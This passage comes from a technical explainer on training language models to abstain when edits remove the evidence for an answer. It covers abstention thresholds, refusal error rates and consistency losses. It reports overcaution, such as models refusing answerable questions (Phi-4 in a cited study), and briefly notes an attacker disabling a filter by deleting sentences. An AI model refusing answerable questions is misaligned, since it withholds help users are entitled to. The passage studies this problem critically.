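A defence that guarantees an unchanged answer is wrong when a deletion removes the evidence for that answer. The model needs to be able to output "no answer", and it needs training examples in which that output is correct. SQuAD's unanswerable questions are such examples. A tester can make more by deleting the evidence for answerable questions and changing the correct answer to "no answer", as MuSiQue does with whole paragraphs.

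Someone must first check, as Deng and colleagues did, that no other evidence remains in the passage, or the changed answer key may be wrong. The examples should also match in length, or the model may learn that a short passage means "no answer".

A trained model still has to decide when to abstain. Let *u* be its probability that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and *a* the probability that its best answer is right if the passage does. On SQuAD's exact-match score, abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*a*. Abstaining is therefore better when

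*u* > *a* / (1 + *a*).

For *a* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.44. The model will refuse an answerable question whenever it overestimates *u* by enough to exceed this threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some of these refusals but also allows more answers without evidence. Only a model that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions more accurately can reduce both errors.

The balance also depends on how many unanswerable questions a model receives in use. Suppose that, after training, a model declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

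| Unanswerable questions | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 |

On a test set where half the questions are unanswerable, about 11% of the model's refusals are mistakes. If only one question in 20 is unanswerable, about 70% of refusals are mistakes. A refusal threshold tuned on the first set would make the model frustrating to use on the second.

These rates are invented, but real models do refuse answerable questions. Phi-4 refused almost a fifth of them in Chen and colleagues' tests. Feng and colleagues trained models on reduced questions without lowering ordinary accuracy, but a question of a word or two is much easier to recognise as incomplete than a passage missing one sentence.

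### Why one objective can't serve both aims

Training for agreement usually combines two goals, which a general formula makes explicit. If *x* is the original text, *y* its correct output and *x*′ the edited text, then

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + λ × disagreement between the outputs on *x* and *x*′.

Training minimises the loss, and λ sets the weight given to agreement between the model's predictions for *x* and *x*′. Rewarding agreement is appropriate when *x*′ is a faithful paraphrase, but not when *x*′ no longer contains the evidence needed for the prediction.

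Disagreement can be measured by summing the squared differences between each output's probabilities before and after deletion. On the full passage about Sam's wedding, a model gives the Shire a probability of 0.9 and the other four places 0.1 in total. If these probabilities stay the same after the evidence sentence is deleted, the disagreement is zero. If the model correctly moves to 0.9 for "no answer", 0.05 for the Shire and 0.05 for the other places together, the disagreement is about 1.5. The formula therefore gives the correct response a larger penalty than the unsupported one.

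A guarantee has the same problem. Huang and colleagues note that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A classifier with a guarantee against any one-word edit has to label both the same, so it must be wrong about one of them. Their training method adds to the risk because, like Hase and colleagues' method, it uses heavily damaged texts, which may keep their labels after losing the words that justified them.

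Training a model to abstain after every deletion would cause the opposite error, oversensitivity. If someone deletes one complaint about the acting from the invented review, the other complaint is still there and "negative" is still correct, so the model should not abstain. An attacker could also stop a filter trained this way from working by deleting any sentence.

A defender can combine the aims by giving each edited text its own correct output, but a person or program has to determine that output. In Blohm and colleagues' study, a human reader could still work out nine of 20 answers after the deletion. Training a model to abstain on all 20 would teach it to refuse nearly half of them wrongly, while keeping all 20 original answers would teach it to guess on most of the other 11.
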